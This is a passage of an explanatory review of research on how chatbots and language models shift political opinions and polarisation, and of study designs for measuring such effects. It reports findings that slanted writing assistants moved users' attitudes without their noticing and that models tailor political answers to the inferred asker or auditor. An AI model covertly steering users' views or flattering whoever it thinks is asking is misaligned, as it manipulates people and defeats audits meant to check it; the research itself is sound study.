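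A bot from the other party that agreed with people reduced the gap by 5.3 points, mostly because they felt warmer towards that party. A bot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because they felt cooler towards their own side, which is doubtful progress. A disagreeing bot from the other party also seemed to help, but this result disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the bot's stance. None of the bots measurably changed people's own positions on the issue. At least four weeks later, the differences in warmth had gone. People also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so an app that offered them might struggle to keep its users.

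### Arguing for and against one's own view

Teachers often have students argue for a position they reject, because coming up with the arguments may make them more open-minded. When people argued with an AI, defending their own view worked better at first. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view, most of them with a chatbot and 58 in an essay. Two weeks later, the researchers invited people back to do the same with a new topic.

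People who defended their own view against the AI became less hostile to those who disagreed with them, and their opinions moved further towards the other side than those of people who played devil's advocate (d of about 0.2 for both). Users who defend their own view hear a good case for the other side from the AI, without having to invent it themselves. Playing devil's advocate with an AI reduced hostility no more than writing an essay did, and it left people with less understanding of the other side's perspective in the moment (d = 0.53). A cooperative tone from the AI helped devil's advocates but made no difference to people defending their own view.

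The devil's advocates did report slightly more willingness to consider other people's points of view at the start of the second session (d = 0.17). The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, and the comparison group of essay writers had only ten people, so the delayed benefit is only a hypothesis for further research. People who defended their own view against the AI ended up less supportive of democratic norms than people who defended it in an essay (d = 0.35), which should worry anyone who plans to use these exercises in schools.

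### Moving opinions and reducing hostility

| Conversation | Own opinion | Division between the parties | What remained later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bot argues for an assigned side (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Moved 9.4 points | – | 36–42% after a month |
| Discussion with no assigned side (Hewitt and colleagues) | Moved in the same direction as in deliberative polls | Gap in opinions unchanged | – |
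| Bot plays a typical Republican (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | – | Democrats 10 to 12 points warmer | About 1 point after a week |
| Bot from the other party agrees (Kim and colleagues) | No change | Gap in warmth 5.3 points smaller | Gone after a month |
| User defends own view against a bot (Zhu and colleagues) | Moved towards the other side | Less hostility | – |

Chatbots change opinions most when they argue for one side and make many claims, and when the user disagrees or hasn't thought much about the issue. Hostility falls when people learn something unexpected about the other party, which can happen without anyone changing their mind about a policy. A neutral policy discussion teaches people about the policy but not about their opponents, which may be why it changed opinions without reducing hostility between the parties. Many people would probably choose a bot that shares their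 party and opinions, but talking to it is unlikely to change their views or make them less hostile.

The gains in warmth also seem to fade faster than changes of opinion. Perhaps a person who has learned something about postal voting rarely hears it contradicted, but sees new reasons to dislike the other party in the news every day. No experiment has yet compared the two effects in the same people. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest repeating the conversations, but it is not yet known whether that would build lasting goodwill.

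### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

A model can also mediate between people. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement.

Suppose five residents disagree about closing the high street to cars. Each writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the one with the best predicted rankings. The residents read it and write criticisms. A shopkeeper might object that it ignores deliveries. The first model then drafts new versions that take the criticisms into account, and the group chooses among them.

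In the British experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a trained mediator might have done better. The machine did not check facts. Like the bridging algorithm in Community Notes, it looked for wording that people on different sides would approve of, so its statements could repeat a false belief that the group shared.

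*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes a lighter form of mediation, in which a model only suggests wording. Pairs of people who disagreed about a divisive issue chatted online, and the model suggested more constructive ways to phrase some of their messages before they were sent. The writer could send a suggestion, edit the message or ignore the advice. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and strengthened people's commitment to treating opponents as legitimate participants in democracy.

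AI help with writing can also make a discussion worse. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into small discussion groups and gave some groups AI tools, such as suggested replies or feedback on drafts. Some of the tools made people write more, but readers found the discussions lower in quality and less authentic. Readers may value an AI-polished message less if they suspect the sender didn't fully mean it.

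### A bot among the neighbours' answers

On social media, a chatbot's message appears alongside what other people say. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, simulated this setting with 1,265 people around the 2024 American election. Participants rated how much they believed a true or false political statement, then saw three other answers and could revise their own. All three answers came from other participants in the control group, while in the treatment group one came from a bot that drew on news articles and matched its style and sources to the reader.

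People who saw the bot's answer moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. When they could choose whose answers to see next, 70.2% followed the bot at least once, and the humans they followed were also more accurate than those in the control group. Part of this last difference may arise because everybody in the treatment group had a bot, which had probably made the people available to follow more accurate as well.

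The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true, information a real chatbot won't always have. The experiment therefore shows how much influence a reliably correct bot could have among competing voices. A bot with the wrong answer might have been just as popular. The researchers also didn't test a bot with a standard message, so the experiment can't show that personalisation caused the result. Personalisation added little in the British trial.

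### Suggestions that finish the user's sentence

A writing assistant can change the opinion of the person it is helping. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, a post on the research blog beSpacific, reproduces the summary of a *Science Advances* paper from March 2026. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant offered to complete their sentences with text that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Most of them did not notice the slant or its effect on them. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text had a weaker effect, so writing with the assistant must have added to it.

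Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Warnings work better against chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before the chat gave people some protection against being persuaded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of notice on 60 British policy issues. A plain label had little effect, but showing people the chatbot's instructions, including the position it was told to argue for, reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. The researchers picked issues on which chatbots are especially persuasive, so the benefit may be smaller on other issues.

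The difference makes sense if a warning works by making people distrust arguments from a particular source. In a chat, the arguments clearly come from the bot. But someone who accepts half a sentence from a writing assistant and writes the other half will probably remember the whole sentence as their own.

### Which users a model agrees with

Users also influence models, some more than others. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fed arguments from 5,376 old debates on the website Debate.org to four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Other language models judged whether each reply accepted the user's argument. By the last turn, the models had accepted the arguments of 39.0% of left-wing users, 15.5% of right-wing users and 3.3% of radical-right users.

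To test whether the models simply held left-leaning positions and agreed with people who shared them, the researchers ran nearly 150,000 further conversations with simulated users. In some, left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position. Both might oppose a tax increase, for example, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because the state takes too much. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that the models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. The pattern held when two opposing users took part in the same conversation, so the models weren't just agreeing with whoever was speaking.

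Since the reasons differed, the models may have been responding to the arguments more than to the people. Some of the radical right's arguments may also have been worse, although the researchers varied how knowledgeable the users sounded and checked a sample for comparable quality. The human voters on Debate.org didn't see nearly as large a difference between the political camps. The study did not test Grok or the other leading commercial chatbots, which may behave differently.

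The researchers largely removed the gap by changing the models' training text. They trained copies of two Qwen models on political articles from Wikipedia, and other copies on matching articles from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the smaller model, the left-wing advantage was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia; in the larger model, it was 8.6 and 0.1. If a similar model answered questions under posts about the high street, its maker's choice of training text could affect whether the shopkeepers or the cyclists were more often told they had a point.

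## How to tell whether a model changed public opinion

Suppose support for closing the high street falls by 3 points in the year after residents start asking a chatbot about it. The chatbot may have caused the fall, but so may a wet summer, a bankrupt bookshop or higher parking charges. To attribute the fall to the chatbot, researchers have to know what residents would have believed if it had behaved differently and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that, so they need a comparison group whose opinions can stand in for it.

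### Compared with what?

The alternative could be a town without the chatbot, a town whose chatbot lacks one behaviour, such as a slant, or a town where people still read what the chatbot replaced. The choice matters because a resident who gets a mildly slanted account of the closure may end up better informed than one who reads nothing, but have more one-sided views than one who reads the local paper.

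In a trial reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025), the effect of talking to a model depended on whether the model had been told to argue for one side. Voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 points towards that model's own measured position, but this average combined models with and without the instruction. The instruction shifted attitudes by more than 10 points, enough to account for the whole average. Conversations without it had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had said in advance would interest them. The 3.5-point average is accurate, but it is not evidence that a model's latent bias moves voters.

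This fits poorly with the small effect size (d = 0.14) for GPT-4o's default history summaries. But that experiment compared the summaries with Wikipedia, which has its own framing, and it tested the effect of reading a text rather than having a conversation.

To isolate the effect of one model behaviour, researchers have to keep the rest of the tool the same. In *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, Thaler and Wang (2026) plan to do this for a model's memory. All participants will discuss politics with an AI interviewer and then predict future events with an AI assistant, but only some of the assistants will have access to the interview. Since everyone will use AI for the same tasks, any difference between the groups should come from the assistant knowing the user's views.

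Comparing a model fairly with the source it replaced is harder, because that source differs from person to person, and often there was none. The Zurich researchers used the average human comment, which is a weak baseline. Li and Bakker came closer to a fair comparison by keeping only the ratings from people who had rated both the AI and the human notes on a post.

### What gets in the way

People choose whether to use chatbots, and the Reuters Institute found that using them for news is more common at both political extremes. If chatbot users hold firmer opinions than non-users, they may well have held those opinions before they started using chatbots. Researchers can adjust for age, education and political interest, but they rarely know what made somebody try a chatbot in a particular week. A resident may, for example, turn to a chatbot because they have just begun to doubt the local council.

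Users of the same chatbot also get different answers depending on how they word a question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) changed politically loaded words in a question without changing what it asked, and the models' answers moved towards the side that uses those words. In all seven models of the main analysis, adding political assumptions to the question moved the answers further. A resident who asks about "the war on motorists" and one who asks about "safer streets" may therefore each get some support for what they already think.

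During breaking news, a model can state basic facts correctly in one conversation and wrongly in another. In September 2025, a week after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed, researchers had people discuss conspiracy theories about the killing with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the model wrongly told 34 of them that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis because dropping them would have made the randomly assigned groups less comparable. Nobody can tell which people in the control group would have received the same false answer, so the matching people could not be dropped from that group.

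Companies also change their products during a study. Aral and colleagues ran identical searches in 2024 and 2025, and the share that Google answered with an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67% in the United States. For searches about Covid, it rose from 1% to 66% worldwide. A study of vaccine beliefs that ran from 2024 to 2025 would have measured the effects of two quite different products, possibly without the researchers knowing.

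Chats are also private. Researchers can learn little about them from publishers' records because only 4% of people who use chatbots for news regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. Asking people what they saw is unreliable too, because someone who glanced at a summary above the search results may remember the fact but forget where it came from.

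Effects can spread to people who never used the tool, which researchers call interference. If half of a town's residents get a chatbot and repeat its best argument to their neighbors, the other half will hear it too. Opinions then shift in both groups, so the difference between them is small even though the chatbot has influenced the whole town.

Demand effects are another obstacle. To limit them, Zhu and colleagues told people that they were contributing opinions to train an AI, and presented the choice of which side to argue as a role-playing game. Such a cover story can also distort answers, since people who think they are training an AI may argue more carefully than usual.

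The comparison is even harder over time, because effects can fade or build up while the news changes everyone's views. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-written warnings about election rumours, as articles or chatbot conversations. They surveyed 5,432 people then and 4,385 in the week after the election. The warnings raised confidence in the election at first, but the gain did not last beyond the vote. By the second survey, everyone knew who had won, and supporters of the winner tend to trust an election more. The comparison is still fair because people were randomly assigned and the news reached both groups, but it can't show whether the effect would have faded without that news.

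### Why a national poll can miss a real effect

An experiment with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if each group has about

n = 15.7 / d²

people, where d is Cohen's d. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 keeps the risk of missing a real effect at 20%, and the 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

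The formula gives 15.7 / 0.14², or about 800 people per group, for the d of 0.14 from the default GPT-4o summaries. That is enough if everyone in one group reads a summary. If a researcher instead compares two whole populations, and only 10% of one population reads such summaries, the average effect is 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.014, and each group needs 15.7 / 0.014², or about 80,000 people. Cutting exposure to a tenth multiplies the necessary sample by a hundred because the formula squares d.

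Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each, one before a model's news summaries launch and one after, can reliably detect a shift in average opinion of about 0.125 standard deviations. If only 10% of the public read the summaries, those readers would have to move by an average of 1.25 standard deviations, an enormous effect, to produce a shift that large. An unchanged poll result could therefore mean that the summaries had no effect or that they had a considerable effect on the people who read them. If the result does change, an election campaign or a scandal is a much more likely cause than the summaries.

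Even so, an average effect of 0.014 could move about 0.56% of people across the midpoint, or nearly 170,000 in a referendum with 30 million voters.

Because polls are so insensitive, researchers may instead estimate a shift in national opinion from a laboratory effect. The estimate should account for how many people use the chatbot, how many of them raise the subject, and how much of the effect lasts. Suppose a trial finds that one conversation moves opinion by 4 points, and a fifth of adults use the chatbot. Multiplying these gives a national shift of 0.8 points. But if only one user in ten raises the subject, and half of the effect is gone by polling day, the shift is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.04 points, a twentieth of the first estimate.

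Trial conditions make this kind of overestimate likely. In one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, participants had to stay on the page with the chatbot for at least 30 seconds before they could continue. Ordinary users can leave at once. Few of the conversations Zu studied touched on politics.

People outside a trial hear accusations that a chatbot is politically biased, which can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. The chatbot persuaded participants less if they had first read that its training data favoured the other party.

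*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to cause lasting, large-scale changes in opinion, because most people will go on seeing little political news. This is a good reason to distrust the largest forecasts. But scaling up a laboratory effect from one conversation can also give too low an estimate, because it leaves out repeated use, what users tell their friends, and what journalists who relied on the chatbot pass on to readers.

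### What each design can establish

| Design | What it can estimate | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey experiment | The effect of a text or chat on the people who take part | They pay about as much attention outside the study |
| Browser extension | The effect of one change to a real product in normal use | Desktop users who install it resemble other users |
| Encouragement to use a tool | The effect on people who use it because of the encouragement | The encouragement changes opinions only through the tool |
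| Staggered launch | The effect of a feature's arrival in a place | Places with and without it would otherwise have changed alike |
| Outage or ban | The effect of losing access for a while | The timing has nothing to do with opinion, and few people get round it |
| Panel linking usage logs to surveys | How opinions change after different amounts of use | Nothing else explains both the use and the change |

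Survey experiments are the cheapest way to test a single behaviour, and they let researchers control every word that people see. Browser extensions offer less control but more realistic conditions. The best example is the experiment that hid Google's AI Overviews, and the same method could measure effects on opinion if researchers added a political survey at the end. But few people agree to install such software. When Gauthier and colleagues offered participants in their X experiment extra money to run an extension that recorded their feeds, 784 of about 6,000 did so at the start and 599 of about 5,000 at the end.

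Encouraging some people to use a tool works well when researchers can neither force people to use it nor withhold it. Eke and colleagues are using this method with about 3,000 university students in Benin, around the presidential election of 12 April 2026 (*AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, 2026). They encouraged a third of the students to use a chatbot on WhatsApp and another third to use the same chatbot plus a fact-checking one. The project pays for the students' chatbot use and logs it. Surveys measure what the students know, whether they voted and for whom.

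In a trial like this, encouraged students who never open the chatbot dilute the result. Suppose encouragement raises the share of users from 30% to 70%, and the encouraged group scores 2 points higher on a political quiz. Encouragement changed the behaviour of only 40% of the group, so using the chatbot raised those students' scores by an average of 2 / 0.4 = 5 points. This correction can be large: in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's customer service staff, the estimated effects of using an AI assistant were about four times the effects of having access to it.

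The correction is valid only if the encouragement has no effect other than getting students to use the chatbots. Eke and colleagues encourage students with quizzes that carry rewards, and a student who wants the reward may also start listening to the radio news. The estimated effect of the chatbots would then include what students learned from the radio. The researchers also assigned students individually, at just two universities, so some in the control group will probably hear the chatbot's answers from their friends. With 1,000 students in each group, the trial can detect a difference of about 0.125 standard deviations between groups. If the encouragement gets half of the students to use the chatbots, that corresponds to an effect of 0.25 standard deviations among those students. The trial is a good test of whether first-time users learn from chatbots, but it may well miss a small slant.

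Staggered launches cover far more people, but the comparison is often rough. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan had to substitute languages for countries because Wikipedia's public figures do not show where readers live. They left out Spanish because its readers are spread across the United States, Spain and Mexico.

A similar study of opinion could compare surveys in France, where Aral and colleagues found no AI Overviews in 2025, with surveys in neighbouring countries. But because France would be the only country in the comparison without the summaries, the effects of a French election or pension strike could be mistaken for effects of their absence. A much better design would be to launch the summaries region by region within a country, in random order. Companies could easily do this because they often release features gradually.

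Panels that link usage logs to repeated surveys show who asked what and when, and they are the only one of these designs that can follow years of ordinary use. By themselves, they can't separate a tool's effects from the reasons people chose to use it. Someone who asks about immigration more often and whose views harden may be reacting to events at work rather than to the chatbot. But when researchers randomly encourage some participants to use the tool, they can use the logs to measure how much each person used it, which a survey alone can't do reliably.

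### ChatGPT's launch, its outages and two bans

Among studies of a model's launch, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring public opinion. It uses 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest forum for political news, to compare the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it. The same months a year earlier served as the control. The study measures slant by how often each comment used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants".

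After ChatGPT launched, liberal-leaning users sounded more liberal and conservative-leaning users more conservative. The average shift would move the median user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less toxic and hostile. Wang and colleagues think that comments written with ChatGPT tended to politely echo the posts they answered.

The evidence that ChatGPT caused the split is weak. Wang and colleagues could not observe who used it, so they relied on a detector and treated the 30% of comments with the lowest human scores as AI-assisted. The detector seems to have misjudged many human-written comments. It gave the average comment in the whole sample only a 28.6% probability of being human, even though three of the four periods compared came before ChatGPT existed.

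The way the study sorted users could also produce an apparent split without any help from ChatGPT. It classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to the end of November 2021, which includes the autumn of the control year. Some people will have counted as liberal because they happened to sound unusually liberal that autumn, and they would probably have sounded more moderate by the winter anyway. If both groups moved towards the centre in the control year for this reason, a year without that movement would look like polarisation by comparison. The distortion should be greatest among people who comment rarely, because a handful of comments decides their label. Wang and colleagues found the split concentrated among these people, and attribute it to their heavier use of ChatGPT.

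The fall in toxicity depends less on how the study classed users, but it could have another cause. The American midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's launch, and arguments may have cooled down afterwards. Wang and colleagues report several tests that make this explanation unlikely. Toxicity also fell in the comments that the detector counted as human. That could be interference, with people answering polite comments more politely, or something other than ChatGPT may have calmed the forum. The study also measured only what people posted, and someone can post a more partisan comment because a chatbot phrased it that way, with no change in what they believe.

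Outages avoid the midterm problem because elections don't cause them. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, used 21 full ChatGPT outages during American stock market hours. For each stock, He compared five-minute intervals during an outage with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. This works for trading because people can change how they trade within minutes of losing access. An opinion formed over months won't disappear in an afternoon, and few pollsters will happen to be interviewing people during an outage. An outage during a major breaking story would be more useful, because people would form their first impressions without the chatbot.

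A ban cuts off access for longer, as when Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, argues that a sudden loss of access allows better estimates than gradual adoption because it affects all users at once, whatever their skill or enthusiasm. This argument is weaker in politics. When Brazil banned X in 2024, conservative users were more likely to get round the ban, and right-leaning news sites became much more prominent on the platform, according to *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026). The change persisted after the ban ended. Comparing posts from before and after the ban would not have separated people who changed their minds from people who left.

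Removing a tool does not necessarily undo the effects of introducing it. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on shifted political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off did not shift them back. If chatbots change which sources people trust or which accounts they follow, an outage or ban could have no effect on opinion even though the launch did. No study of a ChatGPT outage or ban seems to have measured political opinions yet, and if one found no effect, the result would be hard to interpret.

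### When the measuring instrument is a language model

Many studies in this field use language models to score texts, because people can't read a million of them. If the judge model makes random mistakes, real differences look smaller than they are. For example, if it labels slanted and neutral answers correctly 80% of the time, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two chatbots will appear as a gap of about 6. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of 6 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 10. If the judge model is itself slanted, the measured gap may be too large or too small.

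Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) took more precautions than most in *Poli-Bias*. They asked seven models to analyse invented war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim to see whether the analysis changed. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each pair of analyses, scoring the difference from 0 to 15. It scored every pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A second judge model, from another company, also scored all the pairs. Both judges rescored some pairs with the country names hidden, and two people independently scored 50 pairs.

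The most useful precaution was to measure a baseline. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 4.96 for countries in conflict or political tension, but it also scored 2.85 for invented countries and pairs such as France and Germany, so more than half of the apparent bias had nothing to do with a known conflict. Even rewording the opening sentence, without swapping any countries, produced substantial differences. Auditors who ask each question only once will mistake much of this ordinary inconsistency for slant.

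Simulated respondents have a similar weakness. Those that Feroz and Kunst tested exaggerated the effects of rewritten headlines and predicted some effects that did not exist. Simulated respondents can help researchers find confusing questions before a survey starts, but using their answers as evidence that a model changes people's minds is nearly circular, because one language model is predicting how people respond to another.

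Models may also adapt their answers to the researchers who test them. Most political audits find that models lean left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) reproduced this result with six models, then changed only who was asking. They used 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly, and counted how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

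| Who asks | Share of answers closer to Democrats, range across six models |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

When asked to describe who wrote an unsigned question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. In a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, 75% of their responses described the writer as wanting the Democratic answer. Introducing the writer as a university researcher made almost no difference to the models' answers, as one would expect if they were already answering as though to a researcher.

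Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits measure a combination of the model and the kind of person it infers is asking. The large shift supports this, though part of it may have a simpler cause, which is that the model treats "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative's view. The average shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left, but models that already give the Democratic answer three quarters of the time have little room to move further left.

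An audit score can't show what each user reads. A model that looks left-leaning in an audit may give conservative answers to users it takes for conservatives, which would reinforce existing views on both sides without moving the average. Real users rarely state their party, so the effect in ordinary chats is probably weaker than in the experiment. But their wording gives clues, and some chatbots remember earlier conversations. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that many audits still rely on multiple-choice questions or agreement ratings from a single prompt. Auditors would learn more from real users' questions in their original wording.

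Even a correct audit may provide little evidence about influence. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models and found that they had similar effects on beliefs, even though participants rated their conversations with them quite differently. How users feel about a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects their opinions.

### What data researchers can get

Chatbot conversations are much harder to obtain than Community Notes ratings or Wikipedia page views. Zu's largest collection came from people who agreed to release their chats when they used a public ChatGPT service. Such collections are unrepresentative and contain no surveys of what users believed before and after the conversations.

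Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request some of the data that very large platforms and search engines keep private, to study systemic risks in the EU, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators assess the applications. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether publicly accessible data would be enough.

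Progress on data access has been slow. In May 2026, almost seven months after applications opened, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) described a meeting with the companies to help launch the first requests. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) had warned of significant legal, technical and organisational barriers.

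The law clearly covers large search engines and social networks, so a researcher could ask which searches in Germany showed an AI Overview before an election, or which posts a platform's model moved down. It covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a very large platform or search engine. The law lets researchers request data but does not oblige a company to run an experiment. Logs would show exposure far better than surveys can, but people choose their own tools, so without some random variation it would be hard to separate a tool's effect from existing differences between its users and other people. Records of tests in which companies have already given different versions to different users would be especially valuable.

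### A study of everyday slant

Researchers don't yet know whether a slant that nobody asked for changes the opinions of people who use a chatbot for months. To test this, they could recruit adults who already ask chatbots about the news and give them a free assistant for six months. They would randomly assign people either the ordinary version of a model or a version trained to treat both political sides alike, as Phan and colleagues trained a small model to do. A third group would keep its usual habits, so that researchers could measure the effect of having the assistant at all.

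The researchers would keep both versions unchanged but let them search for current news. With participants' consent, they would store the questions and later put each one to both versions. This would show whether the answers people got differed in slant, and whether they also differed in accuracy or length. It would avoid the auditor problem because the questions, and the conversation before them, would come from users. A separate polling company would ask participants about politics among many other subjects, before the start and after one, three and six months. Recruiting only one person per household, from across the country, would limit interference between participants.

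The necessary sample is manageable. Suppose slanted answers on an issue move opinion by 0.14 standard deviations, and half of the participants ever ask about that issue. The average effect is then 0.07 standard deviations, and detecting it requires about 3,200 people per group. Adjusting for each person's answers in the first survey reduces that number, because political opinions are fairly stable. If the first and last answers correlate at 0.8, the first explain 64% of the variation in the last, so researchers need only 36% as many people, or about 1,150 per group. Allowing for a quarter to drop out raises this to about 1,540 per group, or 4,600 for all three groups.

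With these numbers, the margin of error would be about 0.05 either way, so even a result of zero would rule out an effect larger than about 0.1 among the people who asked about the issue. Researchers would need to tell participants at the start that they might get different versions, and at the end which one they had. Researchers could run the study on an open-weight model without any company's permission, though the result would apply to that model's slant and might not hold for ChatGPT's.
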